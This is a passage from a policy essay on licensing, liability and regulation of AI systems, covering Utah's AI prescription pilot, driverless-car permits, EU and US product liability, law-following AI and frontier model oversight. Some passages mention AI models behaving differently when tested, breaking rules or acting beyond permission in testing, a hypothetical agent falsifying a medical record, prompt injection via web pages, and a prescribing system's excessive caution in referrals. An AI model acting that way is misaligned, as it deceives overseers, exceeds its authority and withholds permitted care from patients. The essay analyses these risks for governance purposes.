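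The board's criticism nevertheless had some effect. Two weeks later, officials conceded in the AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term treatment, and that the prescription database lacks laboratory results and doctors' notes. They did not require the full record, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. But they proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state has since done so. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

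Utah says it has not licensed a machine, because each prescription is issued under a human doctor's licence and the state can end an agreement at any time. Eric Bressman, the lead author of the 2025 licensing proposal, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He is right in substance about the later phases, because the system makes the judgement and the prescription is issued under the licence of a doctor who has never seen it.

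Utah expanded the experiment in October 2026, when it authorised a system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Doctronic's initial term ran until the same month, and the state can grant up to two one-year extensions.

### State or federal authority

American states decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device. An AI system that prescribes seems to fall under both authorities. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, but Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that it meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Doctronic would find it hard to claim the exclusion for decision support once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance.

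Utah's agreement doesn't settle the question, because it relaxes only state rules and leaves Doctronic responsible for any federal permission it needs. Doctronic couldn't use the agreement as a defence if the FDA took action. The FDA has shown little sign of doing so. A spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the agency wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, concludes that the system is probably a device and that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts.

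Cicero's Class A licence is meant to avoid the conflict by declaring clinical AI a professional service and not a federally regulated device. But a state can't change a federal definition by renaming the software, and the bill itself authorises nothing that federal device law expressly prohibits. A company with a Class A licence could therefore comply fully with state law and still be selling an unauthorised device.

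Congress could resolve part of the dispute by passing the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs. The bill requires both state permission and FDA authorisation, so an AI system would need a licence as well as product review. According to Bressman, the bill had not left committee by April 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Bressman takes the bill's existence as a sign that current law is at least unsettled.

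### Driverless cars under both approaches

The federal government has long regulated cars as products, through safety standards and recalls, while states have licensed their drivers. When software does the driving, California requires the company to hold permits to operate its cars, and the federal recall system still covers the software.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports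 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which had no fix yet.

The freeway ban dealt with bad driving in one setting. California didn't have to identify the fault in the software or wait for an injury, and it could leave the rest of the service running. But its order applied only in California, and Waymo itself extended the pause to other states.

A recall covers a defect in every affected car, wherever it drives. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because they could hit gates and chains across a road. The company could describe that fault and correct it with an update. When a recall has no fix yet, restricting where the cars may go can protect people.

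Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The freeway ban is compatible with that record, because an average over all roads is weak evidence of how the cars perform on closed freeways, and injury counts exclude cases where a car ignores the police without hitting anyone. A licensing authority can restrict a driver where he is weakest even if he drives well overall.

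Permits also let a regulator act when a company is dishonest. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a collision, but the recall could not correct the company's dealings with the regulator.

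The two systems are easier to combine for cars than for medicine, because American car makers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them. California's permit is therefore often the main check before a driverless car carries passengers. The FDA already controls which medical devices reach the market, so a state licence can look like a way to avoid FDA review.

### Objections to licensing software

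Medical exams are designed for people, and a language model's abilities are more uneven than a doctor's. Supporters of licensing disagree about how serious a problem this is. Bergman's group would require models to pass the same exams as doctors, while Bressman considers a pass no longer meaningful and wants tests for faults typical of these models, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily with the user.

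Doctronic's application for a pilot to renew prescriptions for long-term conditions cited evidence about a different task, diagnosis. In the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI and human clinicians reached the same main diagnosis in 81 per cent of cases. Bressman says Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Supporters of the pilot can reply that its first phase produces those data while a doctor still checks every decision. That reply is fair as long as the state is willing to keep the system in that phase if the results disappoint.

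Scale is a harder problem. A doctor who writes 5,000 prescriptions a year and makes one serious error in every 1,000 makes about five errors a year, while a system with the same error rate and five million renewals a year makes about 5,000. Because the system's copies share their faults, a single suspension or update could stop or correct them all, which no medical board can do with its doctors. But a suspension would leave all the system's patients without it on the same day. Cicero's bill requires each company to have a plan for closing down, including the transfer of patients' data within 72 hours, but this does not give the patients another prescriber.

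Software can't fear losing its licence, but a suspension still protects patients by stopping the system from treating them. It can also deter the company that holds the licence, which can lose money. The deterrent is weaker for the developer of an underlying frontier model. If Utah ended its agreement with a company that rented the developer's model, the developer would lose one customer but could sell the same model to the next applicant. The public database of disciplined systems that Bressman and his colleagues propose would help only if it identified the model as well as the brand.

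Licensing boards also lack the staff to examine a frontier model. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that five AI specialists oversaw Utah's programme and none was a doctor, while the doctors on the state's licensing board had no say at the start. Utah now sends proposals to outside clinicians and plans technical reviews by third parties. A national office could do this work once for all the states, which is the strongest reason to prefer the federal proposals. Cicero's director for health policy attributes most of the resistance to health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but that interest doesn't show that the board is wrong about flecainide.

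### Must a doctor approve every case?

Bergman opposes always requiring a doctor because there are too few doctors. AI that assists doctors can make each of them more productive, but their number still limits how many patients they can treat. He argues that only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors.

The Utah results suggest how much time autonomy might save. Suppose patients make 10,000 requests, and a doctor needs two minutes to review a recommended renewal and five to handle a case the system refers. At the pilot's rates, the system would recommend 7,200 renewals, which would take 240 hours to review, and refer 2,800 cases, which would take about 233 hours. Ending the reviews would save about half of the doctors' time. Correcting the system's excessive caution would save roughly another 70 hours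 without removing a doctor from any case that needs one.

Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, says that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. But the board's standard is higher than ordinary practice. The AI office's memorandum describes busy clinics in which a covering clinician approves renewals from a queue with little individual review. An AI that asks every patient about new symptoms could be more thorough, and a doctor's approval of its recommendations could become a formality. However, doctors in the pilot declined to approve about 3 per cent of recommended renewals even after a second look. Someone would have to show that those cases were harmless before the review could be dropped.

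The rules for AI prescription renewals can differ by drug. A doctor's review adds little when the drug is an allergy tablet, but a patient on a blood thinner needs kidney tests, which a conversation can't replace. For three blood thinners, Utah's officials proposed a first renewal of only 30 days, questions about bleeding before every renewal, a visit to a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor's review twice a year after that. The AI could handle the renewals in between, but only with current laboratory results on file.

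## Responsibility when an AI system causes harm

Suspending a licence protects future patients, but it doesn't compensate anyone the system has already hurt. Suppose a hospital patient's potassium is 6.8 in the morning, high enough to endanger his heart, and a doctor orders a repeat test to rule out a faulty sample. The hospital's AI agent, which is allowed to remove duplicate orders, mistakes last week's result of 4.9 for the current one and cancels the repeat test. Nobody treats the patient, and his heart stops that night. He survives with brain damage.

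Suppose one company trains a frontier model, a vendor builds an agent on it, and a hospital lets the agent cancel tests without asking a doctor. If a cancelled test leads to harm, a court could treat the agent as a defective product and hold its makers responsible, or treat it more like an employee and hold the hospital responsible. Some scholars would also give the agent legal duties of its own.

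### A defective product in EU law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces rules from 1985. Liability under it is strict, so a claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

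The vendor is the agent's manufacturer, and the model is a component. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. A hospital that built a medical agent for its own use would also be a manufacturer, so it could face strict liability even though building in-house can keep the agent out of one high-risk category of the AI Act.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning after release, if it has one, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. They must also consider whether a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. The patient could argue that an agent for following up dangerous potassium results has that purpose.

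#### Updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Another company's updates count as within its control if it has authorised or consented to them. Suppose the model's developer released an update in March that made the agent worse at reading dates. If the agent's vendor had agreed to accept such updates, it could not escape liability by proving that the agent read dates correctly in February.

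The vendor could also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. This defence might work for a kind of failure nobody had seen before. It is much less plausible when the system confuses an old test result with a new one, because a tester can easily stage that error.

#### Evidence

The patient can't see the model, the vendor's test results or the agent's logs. Once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the agent was defective if:

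- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence
- the patient shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

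The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the vendor has, so a vendor that recorded nothing has nothing to hand over and might be better off than one that kept full logs and refused to produce them. The AI Act's duty to keep logs will reduce this problem for high-risk systems when it takes effect. Until then, missing logs may still help the patient by showing that his case is excessively difficult to prove.

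#### Harm outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand must therefore pay for injuries but not for money the agent loses. If the agent had cancelled a payment instead of a blood test, the customer would have to rely on contract law or other national rules. A government agency whose server an agent broke into could not claim under the directive either.

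### The directive's uneven start

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An agent that the hospital bought in 2025 would generally stay under the old rules, although its maker and an injured patient might disagree about whether later updates had made it a new product.

EU countries had until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

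Delay affects patients directly because an EU directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. In a country that has not passed a new law, the patient would have to sue the vendor under the old national rules, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. New national laws can also differ on some points. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

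The European Commission proposed a second directive, on AI liability, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made claims based on a company's carelessness easier to prove. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to apply to testing and development, which would cover agents that cause harm before they are sold. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates companies and does not give an injured patient a general right to compensation, so it can't replace liability law.

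### Is a chatbot a product in American law?

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods. The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her product claims. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged harm came from its design, but did not extend this to its ideas or expressions.

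According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service. The distinction would probably help the hospital patient, because cancelling a test is an action, not expression. It could weaken the case of the man who asks a chat service how much insulin to take. The company could describe a wrong dose as information, and the man would then have to trace his injury to the service's design, such as a missing safeguard against giving doses to people it knows nothing about.

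*Garcia* is a weak precedent. The judge had to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint were true, and refused to allow an early appeal, as the National Law Review notes. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the claims went to trial.

Other cases may produce firmer answers. In February 2026 a California judge brought together at least nine suits against OpenAI in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to halt a related case, also on procedural grounds. In October OpenAI told a Florida court that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

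In the suit closest to the hospital example, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A court would have to decide whether the advice resulted from a defect in ChatGPT's design, and whether he would have gone to hospital sooner without that advice.

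Plaintiffs can also win without calling software a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Unlike strict liability, a negligence claim requires proof that the company failed to take reasonable care.

Congress could settle the classification by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company using an AI system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Like the Healthy Technology Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

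For medical devices, liability also depends on the type of FDA review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety, except those based on a breach of the federal requirements. 510(k) clearance, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to an older product, generally does not block these claims. If the FDA put a new kind of AI agent in class III and approved it, an injured patient could therefore find it harder to sue the vendor than if the agency had cleared the agent through 510(k).

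### When is a wrong output a defect?

Because every AI agent will sometimes be wrong, Herbosch argues that a harmful output alone does not establish product liability in American law. The damage must come from a defect in the agent. He describes two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, the product must be as safe as an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. Under the second, a court asks whether the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and whether not using that design made the product "not reasonably safe".

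The cost-benefit test resembles the Learned Hand formula from negligence law. A company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the vendor's agents cancel 200,000 tests a year and are wrong in 20 cases. On average, one of those errors leads to an injury costing $500,000. For $50,000 a year, the vendor could add a few lines of ordinary code that compare the date of a result with the date of the order. The check would prevent 18 of the 20 errors, avoiding an average of 0.9 injuries and $450,000 in injury costs a year. Leaving it out looks unreasonable, and a court could find the agent defective.

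If the vendor had included the check, the patient could still have been injured by one of the two remaining errors. Eliminating both would save about $50,000 a year on average, but the retraining would cost $5 million. Under the cost-benefit test, the agent would then probably not be defective, even though the patient's injury is the same. The EU's test of expected safety doesn't use this formula, so a European court might decide differently.

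Running the same case many times also helps, because the agent's outputs vary. If the vendor replayed this patient's record 1,000 times and the agent cancelled the test in 600 runs, something in the record would reliably cause the error, and the patient could point to a specific fault. If the agent cancelled the test in only one run, the patient's claim would depend more on whether the vendor should have built a safeguard against occasional errors. The replay is useful only if someone has kept the version of the model that made the mistake.

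Herbosch suggests another argument for the patient. American law distinguishes a bad design from a manufacturing defect, in which an item departs from its design, such as a cracked bottle. A seller is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took every reasonable precaution, so the patient wouldn't need to propose a better design. Herbosch sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. If the model had learned from misdated records, those records would be comparable to faulty parts. But he acknowledges that no established case law supports this, and bad data is only one source of errors.

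A vendor can also reduce its liability with warnings. In medicine, it may be enough to warn the doctor rather than the patient. If the vendor had warned the hospital that the agent sometimes confuses dates and should not cancel tests without approval, its legal position would be much stronger and the hospital's much weaker. A general notice that AI makes mistakes would help the vendor less, because the hospital couldn't tell from it which actions to block.

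### The hospital as principal or employer

In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal is bound by what the agent has authority to do, or appears to outsiders to have authority to do. Employers are also responsible for harm their employees carelessly cause in the course of their work. If a nurse harms a patient by carelessly cancelling a test, the hospital must compensate the patient even if it chose, trained and supervised her well. The hospital can also be directly at fault, for example if it gave the job to an untrained nurse.

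AI agents are not agents in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Employer liability also normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and software that owes no legal duty can't commit one. Comparing AI agents to employees is therefore an argument for changing or extending the law.

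The change would help this patient considerably, because he would have to show only that a competent human doing the same job would have checked the date. He would not have to examine the model or propose a better design. The hospital could not reduce its responsibility by replacing a nurse with software. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Herbosch cites as an example of negligent misrepresentation. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

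Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School make a general version of this argument in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws apply only to someone who acts with a particular intention. If AI has no intentions, a company might avoid those laws by having AI do the work. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards instead, such as reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its conduct. The duties would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the AI.

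The proposed objective standard makes little difference to the cancelled test, because negligence doesn't require intention. It would matter if the agent then wrote in the record that the patient had refused the test. Falsifying a record is usually an offence only if someone does it knowingly, and nobody at the hospital knew the entry was false. An objective standard would let a court ask whether the hospital had taken reasonable steps to stop its agent from making false entries.

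The comparison with employees is less helpful in deciding who the employer is. The hospital assigns the agent's tasks, but the vendor built it, can change it overnight and may run it on its own servers. Principals are generally not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, so a hospital might argue that the vendor was a contractor providing a service. A court would then have to decide who actually controlled the work, as courts already do in cases involving temporary staff.

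Herbosch instead thinks strict liability suits the developers of complex agents, while a deployer should be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. The more a deployer knows about the agent's limits, the more care it should have to take. A patient who doesn't know that an AI is handling his tests can't protect himself, so making him bear the loss would improve nobody's behaviour. However, Herbosch notes that AI can bring benefits its developer isn't paid for, such as lessons that make later versions safer. Developers who had to pay for all the harm might therefore build too little, so he suggests insurance schemes or subsidies to cover part of the cost.

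Reasonable care could require a hospital to use AI. If an agent reliably caught dangerous results that staff missed, a hospital that refused to use it might have to explain why.

### The British rules for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 specifies in advance who is responsible when software takes over driving from a person. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, such as its manufacturer or software developer, agrees to be responsible for how the car drives. The Act calls this company the "authorised self-driving entity". Regulators can fine it, order it to correct a problem, or suspend the authorisation.

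While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". She is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. She must still take over if the car signals her to and she has enough time to respond, and she remains responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

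Compensation works separately, under a 2018 law. The car's insurer pays the injured person, who doesn't have to wait while the manufacturer, software developer and owner argue about the cause. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

A similar law for hospitals could require one company to accept responsibility for each agent before it starts work. The doctor on duty would not be responsible for a cancellation she never saw. If she had approved a clear confirmation request from the agent without looking at it, she would be responsible. An insurer could pay for the patient's care at once and sue the vendor later.

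Responsibility is easier to divide in a car, where the system is either driving or not. In a hospital, a doctor might write the agent's instructions, approve two of its requests, ignore a third and leave it to handle the rest. The law would have to define which of these counts as taking over. Otherwise, vendors would have an incentive to send doctors constant requests for approval, mainly to shift the blame for mistakes onto them.

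### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" in 1980 for harms to which so many people contribute that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The cancelled test is a good example:

| Party | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained a model that sometimes confuses dates | The vendor should have checked dates with ordinary code |
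| Agent vendor | Let the model decide which tests were duplicates | The hospital chose to allow cancellations without approval |
| Hospital | Gave the agent permission to cancel tests | The vendor offered this setting without a warning |
| Doctor on duty | Did not notice that the test had disappeared | Nobody told her |

All four defences may be partly true. If each party had to pay only for its own share, the patient would have to sue all of them and prove how much each contributed.

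The European Union directive avoids much of this by making liability joint and several. When two companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and that company can then claim against the other. A mistake by the hospital doesn't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient, and a contract can't limit it.

The companies can still divide the cost between themselves by contract. A vendor that depends on a frontier developer may have to accept terms that leave it with almost all of the cost, even though the developer knows far more about the model. The directive allows a small software company that supplies a component to negotiate a contract in which the manufacturer using it waives the right to recover costs from the supplier. A frontier developer would not qualify as small, but its bargaining power may get it a similar result where national law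 allows.

If the vendor goes bankrupt, the patient may need to seek compensation from the model's developer. The developer could argue that the defect came from the agent's design or the vendor's instructions, because it sold a general model and no sensible engineer would let such a model cancel tests without checking dates. This defence is convincing if the error was foreseeable and the vendor could easily have caught it. It is weaker if an unannounced change to the model caused the error, because the vendor could have tested thoroughly and still missed it.

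American law could reach the developer in a similar way. According to *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability*, one question in *Garcia* was whether Google could be liable as a component maker because its language models were integrated into a larger system. The court let that claim proceed, but it did not decide that every company selling access to a model is liable for every app built on it.

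The hospital's own liability would usually depend on national rules about medical negligence. The directive would treat the hospital as a manufacturer only in some cases, such as if it substantially modified the system outside the vendor's control. Switching on a setting that the vendor provided probably wouldn't count as such a modification, but connecting the agent to the ordering system with home-made software, against the vendor's instructions, might.

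### Legal duties for the agent itself

Product and employer liability both place responsibility on a person or company behind the agent. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes placing duties on the agent itself. The paper's main concern is the "AI henchman", a capable agent that is loyal to its user and has no regard for the law. A human employee may refuse to destroy evidence because she has a conscience or fears prison. If an AI agent would do it, the user no longer needs a willing human accomplice.

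AI agents in settings such as government would have to comply strictly with a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think such translation is no longer necessary, because frontier models can read laws written in ordinary language and reason about how they apply.

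An AI agent could have legal duties without having rights. Legal personhood includes the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and owe duties, among other things, and lawmakers can assign these separately. A newborn baby has rights but no duties, while an AI agent could have a duty not to falsify records but no right to own anything or to object to being switched off. The law already treats companies as actors even though they aren't human beings, but companies also have rights.

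For the hospital, the proposal would matter most when someone asks the agent to do wrong. If a manager told it to cancel tests for patients who owed money, or to backdate the record after the patient's heart stopped, a law-following agent would refuse. But the agent wasn't trying to break any law when it misread the date, and a firm disposition to obey the law wouldn't have helped it notice that the result was a week old.

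*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt and colleagues, sets out three lines of research: building AI systems that comply with legal rules, using methods of legal interpretation to guide their reasoning, and borrowing legal structures to make them more reliable and trustworthy.

Legal interpretation could have helped with the cancelled test. The hospital's instruction to remove duplicate orders, read literally, covers a second potassium test on the same day. A lawyer would also consider the instruction's purpose, which was to avoid needless blood tests. A repeat test is not needless when a doctor has ordered it because the first result was alarming. An agent that reasoned this way might have kept the test even after misreading the date, or at least asked the doctor. Similarly, under agency law, an agent should act on a reasonable understanding of what the principal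 wants.

### Can training produce a law-abiding agent?

The obvious objection to such a legal duty is that nobody can guarantee a model will comply with it. Developers train models to follow rules, but some of their agents still break them, as the incidents that OpenAI published show. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also obey the law during an evaluation and ignore it once deployed.

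Supporters can answer that the law never guarantees obedience from people or companies. A legal duty would still give developers a target and testers something to measure. Regulators could also keep agents out of sensitive work until their makers had shown good evidence of compliance. This answer supports the duty as a requirement for design and testing, but it doesn't justify removing technical limits or human approval just because an agent has promised to obey the law.

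Defining the duty is also difficult, because laws conflict, differ between countries and often depend on words like "reasonable". An agent that refused every action of doubtful legality could be useless in a hospital, where privacy law might seem to prohibit a message that could save someone's life. Kolt and his colleagues list, as a research question, which laws a particular system should follow. A short list of serious prohibitions, such as a ban on falsifying records, would be easier to test than a command to obey every law.

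### Could makers blame the agent?

If the law places the duty on the AI agent, a company might argue that the agent, not the company, broke the law. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because this status could shield manufacturers from liability. An agent with no money can't compensate the people it harms. An agent with a small fund could be even worse for them if the law limited their claims to that fund.

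The danger comes from letting the agent's liability replace the company's, but the proposal for law-following AI does not require this. Lawmakers could state that a breach by the agent never excuses its maker or operator. The Future of Life Institute's model bill similarly rejects the defence that a model acted on its own.

A duty on the agent could even make companies easier to sue, because it would remove the main obstacle to employer liability. If the law required the agent to take as much care as a competent clerk, cancelling the test could be a wrong by the agent. The court would ask whether a competent clerk would have checked the date on the result, and if so, the hospital would have to pay.

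## Regulating the model or its developer directly

Compensation works for a cancelled blood test because the hospital and its suppliers can pay for the patient's care. It works much less well for harm that no company could pay for, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. Rules on intended use and agent permissions apply only after a company has stated a purpose for the model or a hospital has given it a login, but a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen already has that ability when training ends.

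Developers also use models before selling them. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while reviewing training and evaluation activity. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. That incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents.

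A government that wants to act earlier can examine the model itself, or it can regulate the company that trains it.

### Approving a model like a drug

The maker of a new drug or a class III medical device can't sell it until the FDA is satisfied with the evidence. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed adapting this system to foundation models in *Safe before sale*. Developers would have to prove at set points that a model was safe enough to go further. A year later the AI Now Institute in New York published *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. It valued the FDA's power to keep products off the market because that power makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect.

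The FDA's standard is "safe and effective". For medical devices, the agency judges safety and effectiveness under the conditions of use on the label, weighing probable benefits against probable risks. A frontier model has no such label, so a regulator would have to redefine "safe" and "effective".

The standard could drop effectiveness and cover only a few grave harms. A model would pass if, for example, it gave no real help with biological weapons or its safeguards reliably blocked that help. This is the easiest standard to write, but a model that gave terrible insulin advice would pass.

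If regulators approved a model for named uses, such as translation and programming, approval would still be tied to a label, as it is for drugs. Any other use would be "off-label", as when a doctor prescribes an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. But doctors who prescribe off-label have medical training and see the patient, whereas anyone can type an off-label question into a chat service.

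The regulator could also compare each new model with those already on sale, much as the 510(k) route compares medical devices, but small increases in risk would then compound. If each generation were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, the risk could more than triple twelve generations later (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1).

Weighing all the benefits against all the risks is the most faithful adaptation, but also the hardest to carry out. If a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and its one serious risk is a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the benefits exceed the expected cost as long as the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below 2 per cent. A reviewer who can only put that chance between 0.1 and 5 per cent can't decide, and another thousand tests of how well the model translates text won't narrow the range.

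In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that drugs are the right comparison. Once a drug is on the market, little that its maker does can make it more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think frontier AI is more like the bank, because users find new ways around a model's safeguards and attackers hide instructions in web pages that an agent will read. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se", they write. This is a good argument against relying on a single approval but a weaker argument against requiring one, since a test before release could still stop a model that gives users working instructions for making a pathogen.

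Approval before sale would also come too late to cover a developer's internal use of a model, but drug law suggests a remedy. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA, and it may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule could apply when a developer first deploys a new model on its own systems.

The United States has a similar-looking but much weaker system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Developers can give national security agencies early access to the models with the greatest hacking ability, but the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). In September, Senate negotiators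 wanted to add a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The European track for general-purpose models

The EU imposes binding duties on the companies that provide models, though it doesn't approve the models either. Gardhouse and colleagues note that lawmakers added these rules late in the negotiations on the AI Act and kept them separate from the rules for high-risk systems. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

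For a language model, engineers estimate the training operations that count towards the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. With half as many parameters it would fall below it.

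A smaller model isn't necessarily safer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Models of this type improve through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and do better still when they get more computing time to answer each question. That extra time doesn't count as training, and it's unclear which other operations do. A developer might generate artificial training data with another model, or restart a failed run from the middle, and lawyers could argue for or against counting either one. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold helps only if it notices the model in time.

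#### What the Code of Practice asks for

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that turns the duties for systemic risk into procedures. A provider that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, still has to comply in some other way. The duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

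A provider under the code works through five steps:

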